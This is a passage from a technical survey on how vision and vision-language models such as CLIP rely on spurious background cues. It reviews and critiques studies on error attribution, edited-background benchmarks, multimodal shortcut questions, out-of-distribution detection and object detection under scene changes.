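1. The image encoder divides the picture into patches and computes a vector for each. CCI sorts the patches into seven clusters with similar vectors, which might correspond to the bird, the water and the rocks.
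2. CCI blocks one cluster at a time. The encoder normally combines information from different patches using attention weights, and CCI sets the weights of the blocked patches to zero.
3. CCI measures how far the similarity between the image and the class text falls. If s is the original similarity and sₖ is the similarity with cluster k blocked, the fall is s − sₖ.
4. CCI divides this fall by the sum of the falls for all clusters, which gives the cluster's share of the total.

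Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.30 to "water ouzel", a bird that lives by streams. Blocking the water lowers the similarity to 0.24, blocking the bird lowers it to 0.28, and blocking the other clusters changes nothing. The water therefore accounts for 0.06 of the total drop of 0.08, a share of 75%, and the bird for the other 25%. CLIP's answer may be correct, but it comes mostly from the background.

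To test CCI, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the pixels it rated most important with noise. CLIP's accuracy fell faster than when they chose the pixels with earlier methods, so the regions CCI picks do affect CLIP's predictions.

They then applied CCI to CLIP's errors, using the similarity between the image and the wrong class CLIP predicted. A segmentation model outlined the objects in each image. If the important regions overlapped more with the background than with the objects, they counted the error as background-driven. For the remaining errors, they asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, whether the correct class and the predicted class look alike.

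On CounterAnimal, a CLIP ViT-B/16 model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photos and 46.6% of the hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues attribute 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group to the background. They attribute 60.4% of errors to confusion between similar classes, such as jaguars and cheetahs.

These last three figures are probably percentages of the errors, not of all photos. The model misclassified fewer than half of the photos in either group, so it can't have confused similar classes in 60.4% of them. If so, background-driven errors affected about 2.0% of all easy photos (6.23% of 32.1%) and 3.4% of all hard ones (7.26% of 46.6%). That 1.4-point increase accounts for only about a tenth of the 14.5-point difference in accuracy between the groups.

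### Edited backgrounds

Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR, a set of 33,000 edited images in which the background changes but the object stays the same. They took 50 ImageNet photos from each of 33 classes, including animals, vehicles and furniture, and used an image-editing model to place each object in front of 20 backgrounds, such as a beach and a living room.

CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy was on average 23.78 lower on these pictures than on the original photos. The paper doesn't give a unit, but if the figure is in percentage points, accuracy fell from about 76% to 52%. Accuracy hardly changed for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but it fell by more than 50 for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels.

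This drop seems hard to reconcile with the small share of background-driven errors on CounterAnimal. CCI attributed more errors to the background on the edited pictures, but still only 15.6% of all errors, which corresponds to about 7.5% of the edited pictures. On ordinary ImageNet photos, it attributed 9.1% of errors to the background. If that share also holds for the 33 classes in COVAR, background-driven errors affected about 2% of the original pictures. The errors CCI attributes to the background would then have increased by five to six points, which accounts for less than a quarter of the drop, although the edits were meant to change only the background.

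One reason for the discrepancy is that CCI measures which region contributes most to the chosen class, while an edit shows whether the background changes the answer. The background can tip the balance between two similar classes even if the animal contributes much more to both scores. Suppose CLIP is classifying a photo of a red fox on a road, and the contributions of the animal and the background simply add up:

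| Class text | From the animal | From the road | Total on the road | Total on grass, which adds 0.02 to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Red fox" | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| "Coyote" | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

On the road, CLIP chooses "coyote". The animal supplies 87% of that score (0.20 out of 0.23), so CCI would count the error as object-driven. GPT-4o would probably judge foxes and coyotes to be similar, so the error would also count as a confusion between similar classes. But CLIP gives the right answer on grass, so the background caused the error too. Because an error counted as object-driven can also be caused by the background, a low share of background-driven errors doesn't mean that changing backgrounds has little effect.

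CCI may also underestimate the role of the background for technical reasons. The main text of *Concept Regions Matter* describes blocking patches in every layer of the encoder, but according to the supplement, this happens only in the last layer. By then, the patches showing the bird may already have absorbed information about the water around it. In the supplement, Agarwal and colleagues also report an average background attention of 0.16 for misclassified Waterbirds images. If this is a share of the total, CCI assigned most of the weight to the bird even in these images.

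The object outlines also include other foreground objects, such as a bucket next to a dog. If CLIP predicts "bucket", or uses the bucket as a cue for another class, CCI doesn't count the error as background-driven. CCI can therefore miss shortcuts that rely on objects that often appear together.

The edited pictures may in turn overstate the effect. The editing model may alter details of the object when it redraws the picture, and some combinations, such as a submarine in a living room, are implausible. Agarwal and colleagues asked 41 people to rate how well the edits preserved the object, and the average rating was 4.86 out of 5. However, people might overlook small changes to a lizard's scales that make it harder to tell from similar species. The drop is measured against the original photos, so it includes any such damage. Using the same model to redraw each photo with a background like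 the original would help to measure the damage separately.

Some of the errors probably came from the background. For pictures with a railway track, CLIP's most common answers included "bullet train" and "freight car", which were wrong because neither is among the 33 classes. The other common answers are weaker evidence. For example, "Arabian camel" was the top answer for deserts, but the test set contains camels, so many of those answers may have been correct.

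On real photographs, background errors may be concentrated in a few combinations of object and background. CLIP scored 88.36% on NICO, a collection of photos of objects in different contexts, and did notably worse on only a few classes. It classified some cars in water as ships, and CCI's map highlighted the water and the sky.

The size of the object also matters. When Agarwal and colleagues extended the edited pictures outwards so that the object took up less space, the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and the share of errors that CCI attributed to the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy about as much, to 26.1%, but the background's share of errors was almost unchanged at 16.8%. CounterAnimal leaves out photos in which the animal doesn't fill most of the picture, so it excludes many of the cases where the background is likely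 to matter most.

### Larger models and better data

In CounterAnimal, larger CLIP models have smaller accuracy drops. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the drop is 24.2 points for ViT-B/32, 16.0 for ViT-L/14 and 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14. Going from LAION-400M to the five times larger LAION-2B reduces the drop only slightly, from 20.9 to 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 and from 17.6 to 16.0 for ViT-L/14. Stricter filtering helps more. ViT-L/14 loses 9.4 points when trained on DataComp-1B, which has about half as many image-text pairs as LAION-2B.

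A smaller drop in accuracy partly reflects better recognition of animals in general. The ViT-B/32 model used to choose the photos had an error rate of 32.9% on the easy photos and 63.0% on the hard ones. For ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B, the rates were 10.7% and 20.1%. The hard backgrounds nearly doubled the error rates of both models, although the accuracy of ViT-B/32 fell by about three times as many points.

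COVAR reports a different result for model size. The table compares the CounterAnimal drop with results on the images whose backgrounds were edited. The last column is the overall error rate multiplied by the share of errors that CCI attributes to the background.

| CLIP model | Training data | CounterAnimal drop | COVAR accuracy | Background-driven, share of errors | Background-driven, share of all pictures |
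|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's | 23.5 | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 16.5 | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 15.1 | 56.5% | 17.1% | 7.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 16.0 | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 10.6 | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 10.2 | 59.1% | 15.7% | 6.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 9.4 | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9% |
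| ViT-H/14 | DFN-5B | 9.4 | 63.2% | 16.2% | 6.0% |

OpenAI's larger models recognized more objects, but their rate of background-driven errors stayed at about 7.4%. The two models trained on LAION-2B also had equal rates. Better filtering of the training data lowered the rate slightly, from 6.8% to 5.9% for ViT-L/14 when DataComp-1B replaced LAION-2B. Models trained on curated data therefore did better on both benchmarks, but larger models appeared less reliant on backgrounds only in CounterAnimal, where the accuracy drop also includes errors with other causes.

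The newer SigLIP 2 encoders made background-driven errors on between 7.1% and 16.3% of all pictures, compared with 7.0% for an earlier SigLIP model. The highest figure came from an encoder with 32-pixel patches, and Agarwal and colleagues conclude that smaller patches reduce reliance on backgrounds. However, OpenAI's two ViT-B models have almost the same error rate despite their different patch sizes. CCI's maps are also coarser when the patches are large, which makes it harder to separate an object from its surroundings.

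### Models that answer in words

Many multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures in text, process the picture with a CLIP-style encoder, so they could rely on the same shortcuts as CLIP. Wang and colleagues tested two early ones on CounterAnimal with 20 candidate classes per animal. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 48.0% on the easy photos to 39.7% on the hard ones, and LLaVA-1.5's from 40.1% to 30.1%. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 fell from 86.4% to 72.1% in the same test. LLaVA-1.5 lost fewer points than CLIP but a larger share of its correct answers, 25% compared with 17%.

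In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts in a wider range of questions. They started with 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures, of which GPT-4o got 11,225 wrong. They asked GPT-4o which of these errors a misleading cue could explain, and it picked 1,717. Human reviewers agreed on 194. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in the sunshine, and a model answers that the weather is rainy.

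To build the SpuriVerse benchmark, researchers generated ten pictures with each cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a question only if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. The 124 remaining questions make up only 1.1% of GPT-4o's errors, but this share doesn't measure how common shortcuts are, because the filters removed every case that GPT-4o, the reviewers or the tests on generated pictures did not confirm.

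Backgrounds are only one of the causes. In the most common category, with 37.1% of the questions, models answer about the most prominent thing in the picture instead of the subject of the question. Another 33.1% involve objects that often occur together, as when a model answers that someone on foot is skiing because the picture shows ski poles. A few categories include errors that don't come from spurious cues in the usual sense, such as mistaking a mannequin for a person because the two look alike.

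On the original 124 questions, all 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The best scored 37.9%. GPT-4o scored only 15.3% because the benchmark contains only questions it had already got wrong. For the other models, a score below chance suggests that they tend to choose the same wrong answers as GPT-4o. Accuracy ranged from 23.4% to 51.5% on the generated pictures with the cue, compared with 64.0% to 85.5% on random questions from the same sources. The newest models tested, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, date from 2025, so these scores don't describe the models of late 2026.

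Warning the models about misleading features improved their accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy on the original questions rose from 16.1% to 41.9% when the prompt told it to describe such features and then answer without relying on them. Asking it only to reason step by step raised accuracy to 25.0%.

Further training on the generated pictures helped more, even with cues that weren't in the training set. It raised an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model's accuracy on the original questions with unseen cues from 41.6% to 80.0%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions from 73.4% to 56.8%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model normally relies on shortcuts for some of its correct answers. It may also have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, since that answer was usually wrong in the training questions. Mixing ordinary questions into the training data made the drop smaller, and the model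 then scored 71.2% on the questions with unseen cues and 64.7% on ordinary ones.

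## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and locating new objects

The zero-shot rule always picks one of the listed classes, so it would classify a photo of an empty lake as a waterbird or a landbird. Backgrounds can also cause errors when a system must flag such photos as unknown or locate objects, though much of the evidence comes from classifiers and detectors without a text encoder.

### Scores and thresholds

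The simplest way to flag unknown inputs with CLIP is to take the highest cosine similarity between the image and any class text, and reject the image if this similarity is below a threshold. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, first convert the similarities s₁, s₂ and so on into proportions that add up to one, and use the largest of these as the score:

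score = maxᵢ e^(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/τ)

This conversion, called a softmax, makes the score depend on how far the best class is ahead of the rest. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known classes, it reduced the share of unknown pictures that CLIP accepted from 69.1% to 42.7%.

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), a survey, defines an unknown input for CLIP as one that belongs to none of the class names the user provides. If the only classes are two kinds of bird, a boat is unknown even though CLIP's training data probably contained many boats.

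*Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the two measures that researchers report most often. The false positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR95, is the percentage of unknown images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known images. AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the X-ray experiment, is here the probability that a randomly chosen known image scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. Random scores would give an FPR95 of 95% and an AUROC of 50%.

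The two-dimensional example shows how a background can cause errors in both directions. The table adds a picture of empty water, at (0, 1), and lists each picture's highest score across the two classes.

| Picture | Correct decision | Highest score, skewed text vectors | Highest score, clean text vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | Accept | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Waterbird on land | Accept | 0.28 | 0.60 |
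| Empty water | Reject | 0.80 | 0.00 |

With the skewed text vectors and a threshold of 0.5, the detector accepts the empty water as a waterbird. It rejects the waterbird on land, which scores −0.28 for its own class and 0.28 for "landbird". Changing the threshold can't fix both errors, because the empty water scores higher than the bird. A softmax with τ = 1 doesn't help either, because it gives 0.83 for the empty water and 0.64 for the bird. With the clean text vectors, a threshold of 0.5 gives the right decision for all three pictures.

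A detector can wrongly reject known birds on unusual backgrounds without this showing in its FPR95. If waterbirds on land were as rare among the known test images as they are in the Waterbirds training set, a detector could reject all of them and still accept 95% of known images. FPR95 also doesn't measure whether accepted birds are classified correctly.

### Unknown inputs on familiar backgrounds

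Ming, Yin and Li (2021) made the first systematic study of this problem in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*. They trained a ResNet-18, an ordinary image classifier without a text encoder, on versions of Waterbirds in which 50%, 70% or 90% of the birds were on the matching background. They then tested it on two kinds of unknown input: scenes of land and water without birds, which share a background with the training images, and unrelated pictures (house numbers and two collections of scenes). For each input they computed the energy score, which combines the network's outputs for all classes. The table shows the FPR95.

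| Birds on matching background | Land and water scenes | Unrelated pictures (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.2% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 51.3% |

The network accepted most of the empty scenes even at 50%, where the background didn't predict the class. A familiar background therefore made unknown inputs hard to detect even without a correlation. The correlation seems to have made them harder to detect, but the rise from 59.9% to 74.2% is about as large as the standard deviation between the four training runs, which was 12 to 13 points for the empty scenes.

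The classes the network chose are better evidence of a shortcut. It classified 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds. In a similar test with CelebA, where men were much more common among people with grey hair, it classified 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired. Some of those men may have had grey hair at the sides or looked older, so gender may not explain the whole figure.

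Scores based on the network's internal features helped with only one kind of unknown input. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from an image's features to the nearest class average, allowing for how much the features vary in each direction. In the 70% version, using this score instead of the network's highest class probability reduced the FPR95 from 47.5% to 0.8% on unrelated pictures, but only from 74.7% to 69.4% on empty scenes.

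Ming, Yin and Li also prove that a classifier which uses the background can be arbitrarily confident about an input with no core features. If the two classes are equally common, its confidence in "waterbird" for such an input is

1 / (1 + e^(−2βb))

where b is the strength of the background and β is a positive number that measures how informative the background is. Suppose β is 1 and the background strength in waterbird pictures has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. An empty scene with an average water background then gets 88% confidence, and one with b = 2.3 gets 99%. About a tenth of waterbird pictures have a background at least that strong, so in this example the theorem doesn't depend on absurd inputs. A classifier that ignored the background would give every empty scene 50%.

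One remedy is to train the features to be independent of the background. Zhang and Ranganath (2023) report in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this substantially improved both output-based and feature-based scores.

### CLIP on the same task

CLIP did much better on a Waterbirds test of this kind. Ming, Cai and colleagues report an FPR95 of 5.9% for zero-shot CLIP, using the softmax score and a ViT-B/16 image encoder. The classifier fine-tuned on the skewed Waterbirds training set had an FPR95 of 39.6%. A Mahalanobis score on CLIP's image features did best, at 2.2%.

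This result is compatible with CLIP's poor worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds because the two measure different things. With only two classes, the softmax score depends on the size of the gap between the two similarities, not on which is larger. If CLIP confidently labels a waterbird on land as a landbird, the classification is wrong, but the detector is still right to accept the image. Assuming the two bird names were the only candidates, the low FPR95 also shows that the toy example exaggerates the first error, because real embeddings of empty scenes had smaller gaps than almost all the bird pictures.

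The good result may not depend on CLIP or on text. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) used a pretrained ResNet-50 with no text encoder and no further training on Waterbirds. Scoring each image by its distance to the nearest training images gave an FPR95 of 4.8%, compared with 87.9% when using the class probabilities of a classifier on the same kind of features. Fine-tuning the network on Waterbirds generally made detection worse. Both studies suggest that the damage comes mainly from fitting a classifier to the skewed labels, and that the pretrained features still separate birds from empty scenes.

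Zohrabi and colleagues argue that zero-shot results on Waterbirds don't capture the problem, because a zero-shot model never trains on the skewed data. That objection is fair if the question is how to cope with a skewed training set, but a zero-shot test can still reveal associations that CLIP learned from its web data.

### Prototypes for the rare groups

SPROD, the method that Zohrabi and colleagues propose, represents each class by several average vectors, called prototypes, instead of one. It needs class labels for the training images but no labels for the background. It has three stages:

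1. Rescale all image vectors to length one and average them within each class. This gives one prototype per class.
2. Classify the training images by their nearest prototype. Within each class, make one prototype from the correctly classified images and another for each wrong class that some of the images were assigned to.
3. Reassign each training image to the nearest prototype of its own class, and recompute the averages.

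The score of a new image is its distance to the nearest prototype of any class, and a large distance means the image is probably unknown. The second stage assumes that images misclassified as the same wrong class share a spurious cue with it. The third stage moves the rare-group images that happened to be classified correctly in the second stage.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose 90% of waterbirds are on water, at (0.6, 0.8), and 10% are on land, at (0.6, −0.8), while 90% of landbirds are on land, at (−0.6, −0.8), and 10% are on water, at (−0.6, 0.8). The first stage puts the waterbird prototype at (0.6, 0.64) and the landbird prototype at (−0.6, −0.64). A waterbird on land is closer to the landbird prototype than to the waterbird prototype, so the second stage gives these birds their own prototype at (0.6, −0.8).

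| Picture | Distance with one prototype per class | Distance after refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.16 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.21 | 0 |
| Empty water | 0.70 | 0.63 |

With one prototype per class, a detector must accept distances up to 1.21 to include 95% of the birds, so it also accepts the empty water. After refinement, it can use a much stricter threshold. The empty water moves slightly closer to a prototype too, so the improvement comes entirely from the rare birds moving closer.

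Zohrabi and colleagues compared SPROD with 11 other methods on five datasets, using ResNet-50 features. In Animals MetaCoCo, which they introduced, 24 animals count as familiar, and the detector must reject two others that appear on similar backgrounds. Spurious ImageNet contains photographs of misleading cues without the object, such as a bird feeder without a bird. The table compares SPROD with the highest class probability and with the distance to the nearest training images, which had the second-best average.

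| Dataset | AUROC: class probability | AUROC: nearest images | AUROC: SPROD | FPR95: nearest images | FPR95: SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.3 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| CelebA | 46.0 | 54.5 | 61.6 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| UrbanCars | 38.5 | 91.1 | 97.4 | 42.5 | 19.0 |
| Animals MetaCoCo | 79.7 | 79.7 | 82.1 | 79.9 | 70.1 |
| Spurious ImageNet | 83.1 | 77.4 | 85.3 | 70.4 | 58.0 |

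SPROD had the highest AUROC on every dataset, but its lead over the best competitor was large only on CelebA and UrbanCars. On each of the other three, another method came within 0.2 points. On UrbanCars, using class probability as the detection score did worse than guessing, so the classifier tended to be more confident about scenes without a car than about cars.

SPROD still accepted 93.7% of the bald men in CelebA, so that dataset remains unsolved. One reason may be that a bald man's face looks much like the known pictures, whereas a lake without a bird lacks the main object.

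With CLIP's image encoder in place of ResNet-50, SPROD reached an AUROC of 99.0 on Waterbirds, compared with 98.4 for the zero-shot softmax score. CLIP's zero-shot AUROC was already so high that refined prototypes could improve on it only slightly in this test.

### Mixing backgrounds during training

In *BackMix*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) change the training pictures instead of the score. They first tested how much backgrounds matter, using objects cut out of MS-COCO photographs, with 12 known classes and six unknown ones. They trained ordinary ResNet-18 classifiers on different versions of the pictures and ran four tests. The table shows two of them. In one, all pictures were unaltered. In the other, the known objects were on backgrounds from other pictures, while the unknown objects kept their original backgrounds.

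| Training pictures | Accuracy, unaltered | AUROC, unaltered | Accuracy, swapped backgrounds | AUROC, swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 80.1 | 67.2 | 69.3 | 59.0 |
| Objects on plain grey | 17.9 | 52.7 | 30.2 | 53.0 |
| Objects on random backgrounds | 76.4 | 69.5 | 87.3 | 83.6 |

Training on random backgrounds raised the AUROC by 24.6 points in the swapped test but by only 2.3 points on unaltered pictures. Part of the larger gain may come from the pasted outlines, which only the known objects had in the swapped test. This network had trained entirely on pasted objects, so the outlines could have raised its confidence. When the researchers removed the backgrounds from both known and unknown objects, so that all had cut outlines, the gain was 16.3 points.

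Most datasets don't come with outlines of the objects, so BackMix estimates where they are. For each training picture, it does the following:

1. It takes a second picture from the same batch and finds the regions that contribute most to that picture's correct class. It blanks out the top 25% of pixels, which probably show the object.
2. It cuts a square from the second picture, half as high and half as wide as the whole, and pastes it onto the first picture.
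3. It trains the classifier on the result with the first picture's label, and updates its estimates of where the objects are.

The pasted square covers a quarter of the first picture, so the original object usually stays visible. The classifier needs no extra steps at test time.

In a test with six known and four unknown classes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small pictures, BackMix raised the AUROC of a plain classifier from 67.7 to 91.3 and that of CSSR, a stronger method, from 90.7 to 94.2. These tests don't control the backgrounds, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from relying less on backgrounds. A comparison on larger ImageNet pictures gives some idea of this. Covering part of each picture with a blank square raised the plain classifier's AUROC from 89.9 to 90.4, while BackMix, which pastes in a background, raised it to 91.3, about a point higher than the blank square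 did.

Wang, Mu and colleagues also ran a small test with CLIP. They applied BackMix while tuning CLIP's prompts on one to 16 labelled pictures per class, with CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the unknown. The AUROC rose by 0.4 to 0.6 points, for instance from 91.6 to 92.1 with one picture per class.

### When one attribute hides another

A picture can also be unfamiliar in one respect and familiar in another, such as when it shows a new kind of garment in a known colour. In *Multi-Attribute Open Set Recognition*, Saranrittichai, Mummadi and colleagues (2022) trained networks to identify two attributes of each picture and to flag either as unknown. The networks were again ordinary classifiers, with a shared image encoder and a separate output for each attribute.

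In one dataset, the attributes were the shape and colour of handwritten digits. The researchers trained on all combinations of known shapes and colours, a limited selection of them, or a one-to-one pairing of shapes and colours. The table shows the AUROC for detecting unknown values using the highest class probability. The second dataset shows everyday objects on single-colour backgrounds.

| Training combinations | Digit shape | Digit colour | Object type | Background colour |
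|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.9 | 85.0 | 67.4 | 97.3 |
| Some | 57.4 | 81.8 | 53.9 | 93.9 |
| One-to-one | 48.6 | 74.4 | 52.2 | 95.7 |

With one-to-one training, the networks could no longer detect unknown shapes, but they still detected most unknown colours. This is because, on average, the confidence of the shape output stayed the same when the shape was unknown and fell when the colour was unknown. A detector relying on that confidence would flag a familiar digit in a new colour as an unknown shape and accept a new digit in a familiar colour.

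This is the same problem as the "brown" detector that responds to fur, with colour as the easier attribute to learn. Using a separate network for each attribute didn't help, so the shared encoder wasn't the cause.

The result is less clear on realistic pictures. When Saranrittichai and colleagues placed the objects in photographed scenes, the AUROC for unknown objects was 54.4 even with all combinations, so a shortcut could not lower it much. On photographs of shoes, the AUROC was 45.3 for unknown materials and 67.7 for unknown types of shoe. Confidence in the material fell when the type was unknown, as expected from a shortcut. But the shoe data had no uncorrelated version for comparison, and materials may simply be harder to recognise.

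### Moving an object to another scene

An object detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class and a confidence score. A conventional detector chooses from a fixed list of classes, while an open-vocabulary detector compares regions of the picture with text. In either case, an unusual background could cause the detector to assign the wrong class, give a lower confidence score or draw no box.

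Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, tried to separate these effects. They tested five conventional detectors, including Faster R-CNN and YOLO26, on MS-COCO photographs. In the main experiment, they took 1,079 pictures with one labelled object each and placed the object in other scenes that had no detectable objects of their own.

To measure how well an object and a scene go together, they used normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI:

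NPMI(o, p) = log[P(o, p) / (P(o)P(p))] / (−log P(o, p))

P(o) is the share of pictures that contain the object, P(p) the share that show the scene, and P(o, p) the share with both. NPMI is zero if the object and the scene occur together as often as chance predicts, positive if more often, and negative if less often. If an object appears in 10% of pictures, a scene in 1%, and both in 0.5%, they occur together five times as often as chance predicts, and the NPMI is about 0.30. The researchers estimated these shares by running an open-vocabulary detector on about 1.8 million pictures of scenes. Pizza had an NPMI of 0.87 with pizzerias and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

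After the change of scene, missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector. False detections fell by 33% to 61%, but this fall is hard to interpret because the original backgrounds could contain unlabelled objects, while the new ones had been checked for them.

Zlotnikov and colleagues then looked for any box, at any confidence, that matched each object. They counted a box as a match if its overlap with the object's true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. The table shows how the share of objects with a matching box changed, and how confidence changed for objects that had one both before and after. Each row covers a fifth of the object-scene pairs.

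| NPMI of object and new scene | Change in share with a matching box | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

The detectors missed objects mostly because they proposed no suitable box, rather than because they gave one low confidence. Lowering the confidence threshold therefore recovered only some of the missed objects. The confidence figures probably understate the background's effect because they exclude objects that no longer had a suitable box, which the background may have affected most.

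Detection was also worse in the scenes that suited the object best. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn a narrow range of features for such scenes, such as lighting and scale, which a pasted object doesn't match. But the same pattern also appeared, more weakly, in unaltered photographs. The number of missed objects was 29% to 66% higher in the least compatible fifth, and 8% to 23% higher in the most compatible fifth, than in the middle fifth. These groups contain different objects, so differences in size and crowding may contribute. For example, a dining table in a restaurant is often partly hidden.

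Training on altered pictures reduced the problem. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained a YOLO detector with about 11,000 extra pictures in which they had changed an object's background, size, angle or position. On ordinary photographs, the retrained versions missed 9% to 21% fewer objects than a version trained without them, and their average precision was 1.1% to 2.6% higher. The retrained versions also proposed 22% to 36% more boxes, which may explain part of the drop in missed objects.

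### Context as evidence

A detector that ignored the background would often do worse. Cars are usually on roads and fish in water, so the background can help identify an object that is small, blurred or half hidden. In the first BackMix experiment, training on random backgrounds lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 80.1% to 76.4%, though it improved detection of unknown objects.

The clearer the object is, the less the background should count. Suppose a distant shape looks three times as likely to be a car as a boat, but boats are 50 times as common as cars on open water. If appearance and background are independent given the class, one can multiply the two ratios. The odds of a car are then 3 to 50, and "boat" is right about 94% of the time. If the object is close and looks 1,000 times as likely to be a car, the odds become 1,000 to 50 in favour of a car, so "car" is the better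 answer despite the water.

Using the background becomes a shortcut when a model gives it too much weight for the pictures at hand. The 50-to-1 ratio may be right for holiday photographs but wrong for pictures of a flood, where cars in water are common. A system for flood rescue should therefore give the water less weight than one for sorting holiday photographs. The background is also poor evidence that an object is present at all, since most pictures of lakes contain no waterbird. Multimodal language models can make a similar mistake by describing objects that suit a scene but aren't in it.

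### Correcting an open-vocabulary detector during use

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *FACTOR*, work with Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector whose text encoder is BERT, a language model, rather than CLIP's. FACTOR tries to find and correct unreliable predictions without retraining the detector. It works as follows:

1. It makes one altered copy of the test picture by changing brightness, contrast, blur, noise, texture and weather effects, one after another.
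2. It runs the detector on both pictures and pairs the boxes that overlap.
3. For each pair, it measures how far the class probabilities differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if they are identical. It subtracts the picture's average divergence and converts the result into an instability score S between 0 and 1.
4. For each attribute, such as blur, it computes a score A for how well the region matches the attribute's name, and a score R for how closely the attribute's name is related to the class name. Both are between 0 and 1.
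5. It multiplies S, A and R for each attribute, averages the products over the six attributes, and subtracts half of this average from the region's score for the class. It also lowers the confidence of regions with large corrections.

If S is 0.8 and, for every attribute, A is 0.9 and R is 0.7, the average is about 0.50 and FACTOR subtracts 0.25. This would lower a class probability of 50% to about 44%.

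Zhao and colleagues tested FACTOR on street scenes with artificial fog and on two collections of photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and snow. The table shows average precision, where a box counts as correct if it overlaps the object by at least half. BCA+ is the best of the earlier correction methods they ran on Grounding DINO.

| Test | Image encoder | Grounding DINO | BCA+ | FACTOR |
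|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy street scenes | Small | 23.9 | 26.7 | 31.4 |
| Foggy street scenes | Large | 31.3 | 36.2 | 39.2 |
| Damaged PASCAL photographs | Small | 36.0 | 40.7 | 45.2 |
| Damaged PASCAL photographs | Large | 63.2 | 69.3 | 76.3 |
| Damaged MS-COCO photographs | Small | 21.6 | 25.1 | 29.3 |
| Damaged MS-COCO photographs | Large | 36.0 | 40.0 | 45.8 |

The gains are large and consistent, but they require running the detector one extra time on each picture. On one test, this raised the time per picture from 148 to 286 milliseconds.

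It is less clear that the gains come from removing spurious cues. Zhao and colleagues also tested the parts of the correction separately on the damaged MS-COCO photographs, with the small encoder. R alone raised the average precision from 21.6 to 27.8, about 80% of the full gain. R depends only on the names of the attributes and classes, so it is the same for every region of every picture. S alone, which compares the two pictures, raised the average precision to 25.6.

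The formula for the instability score gives 0.5 for a region with average divergence, although the score is meant to be near zero for regions at or below the average. FACTOR therefore corrects stable predictions too, though less than unstable ones.

Blur and fog also hide an object's shape, so a prediction that changes under them doesn't necessarily rely on a spurious cue. FACTOR doesn't alter backgrounds or neighbouring objects, and none of the three tests moves objects to unusual scenes, so the results don't show whether FACTOR would help with the errors that ContextShift measures.

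## Detecting generated images: when meaning itself is the shortcut

A generated-image detector should rely on the traces a camera or image generator leaves in the pixels, not on what the picture shows. This makes CLIP an odd basis for a detector, because its training rewarded it for encoding content.

Many detectors build on CLIP anyway. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a line of them that includes UnivFD, a linear classifier on CLIP's frozen image features, and later methods that adapt CLIP itself. These detectors train on labelled real and generated pictures and usually don't compare images with class names, so they are not zero-shot classifiers. They have to handle unseen generators rather than unseen classes. A detector trained on pictures from ProGAN, a generator from 2018, may have to recognize pictures from Midjourney.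 It has to label these as generated, whereas an out-of-distribution detector would only have to flag them as unfamiliar.

### Does content predict the label?

In collections of general pictures, what a picture shows only weakly predicts whether it is real or generated. In *DGS-Net*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) used the captioning model BLIP to describe each picture, then trained a classifier on the captions alone. The classifier reached about 60% accuracy.

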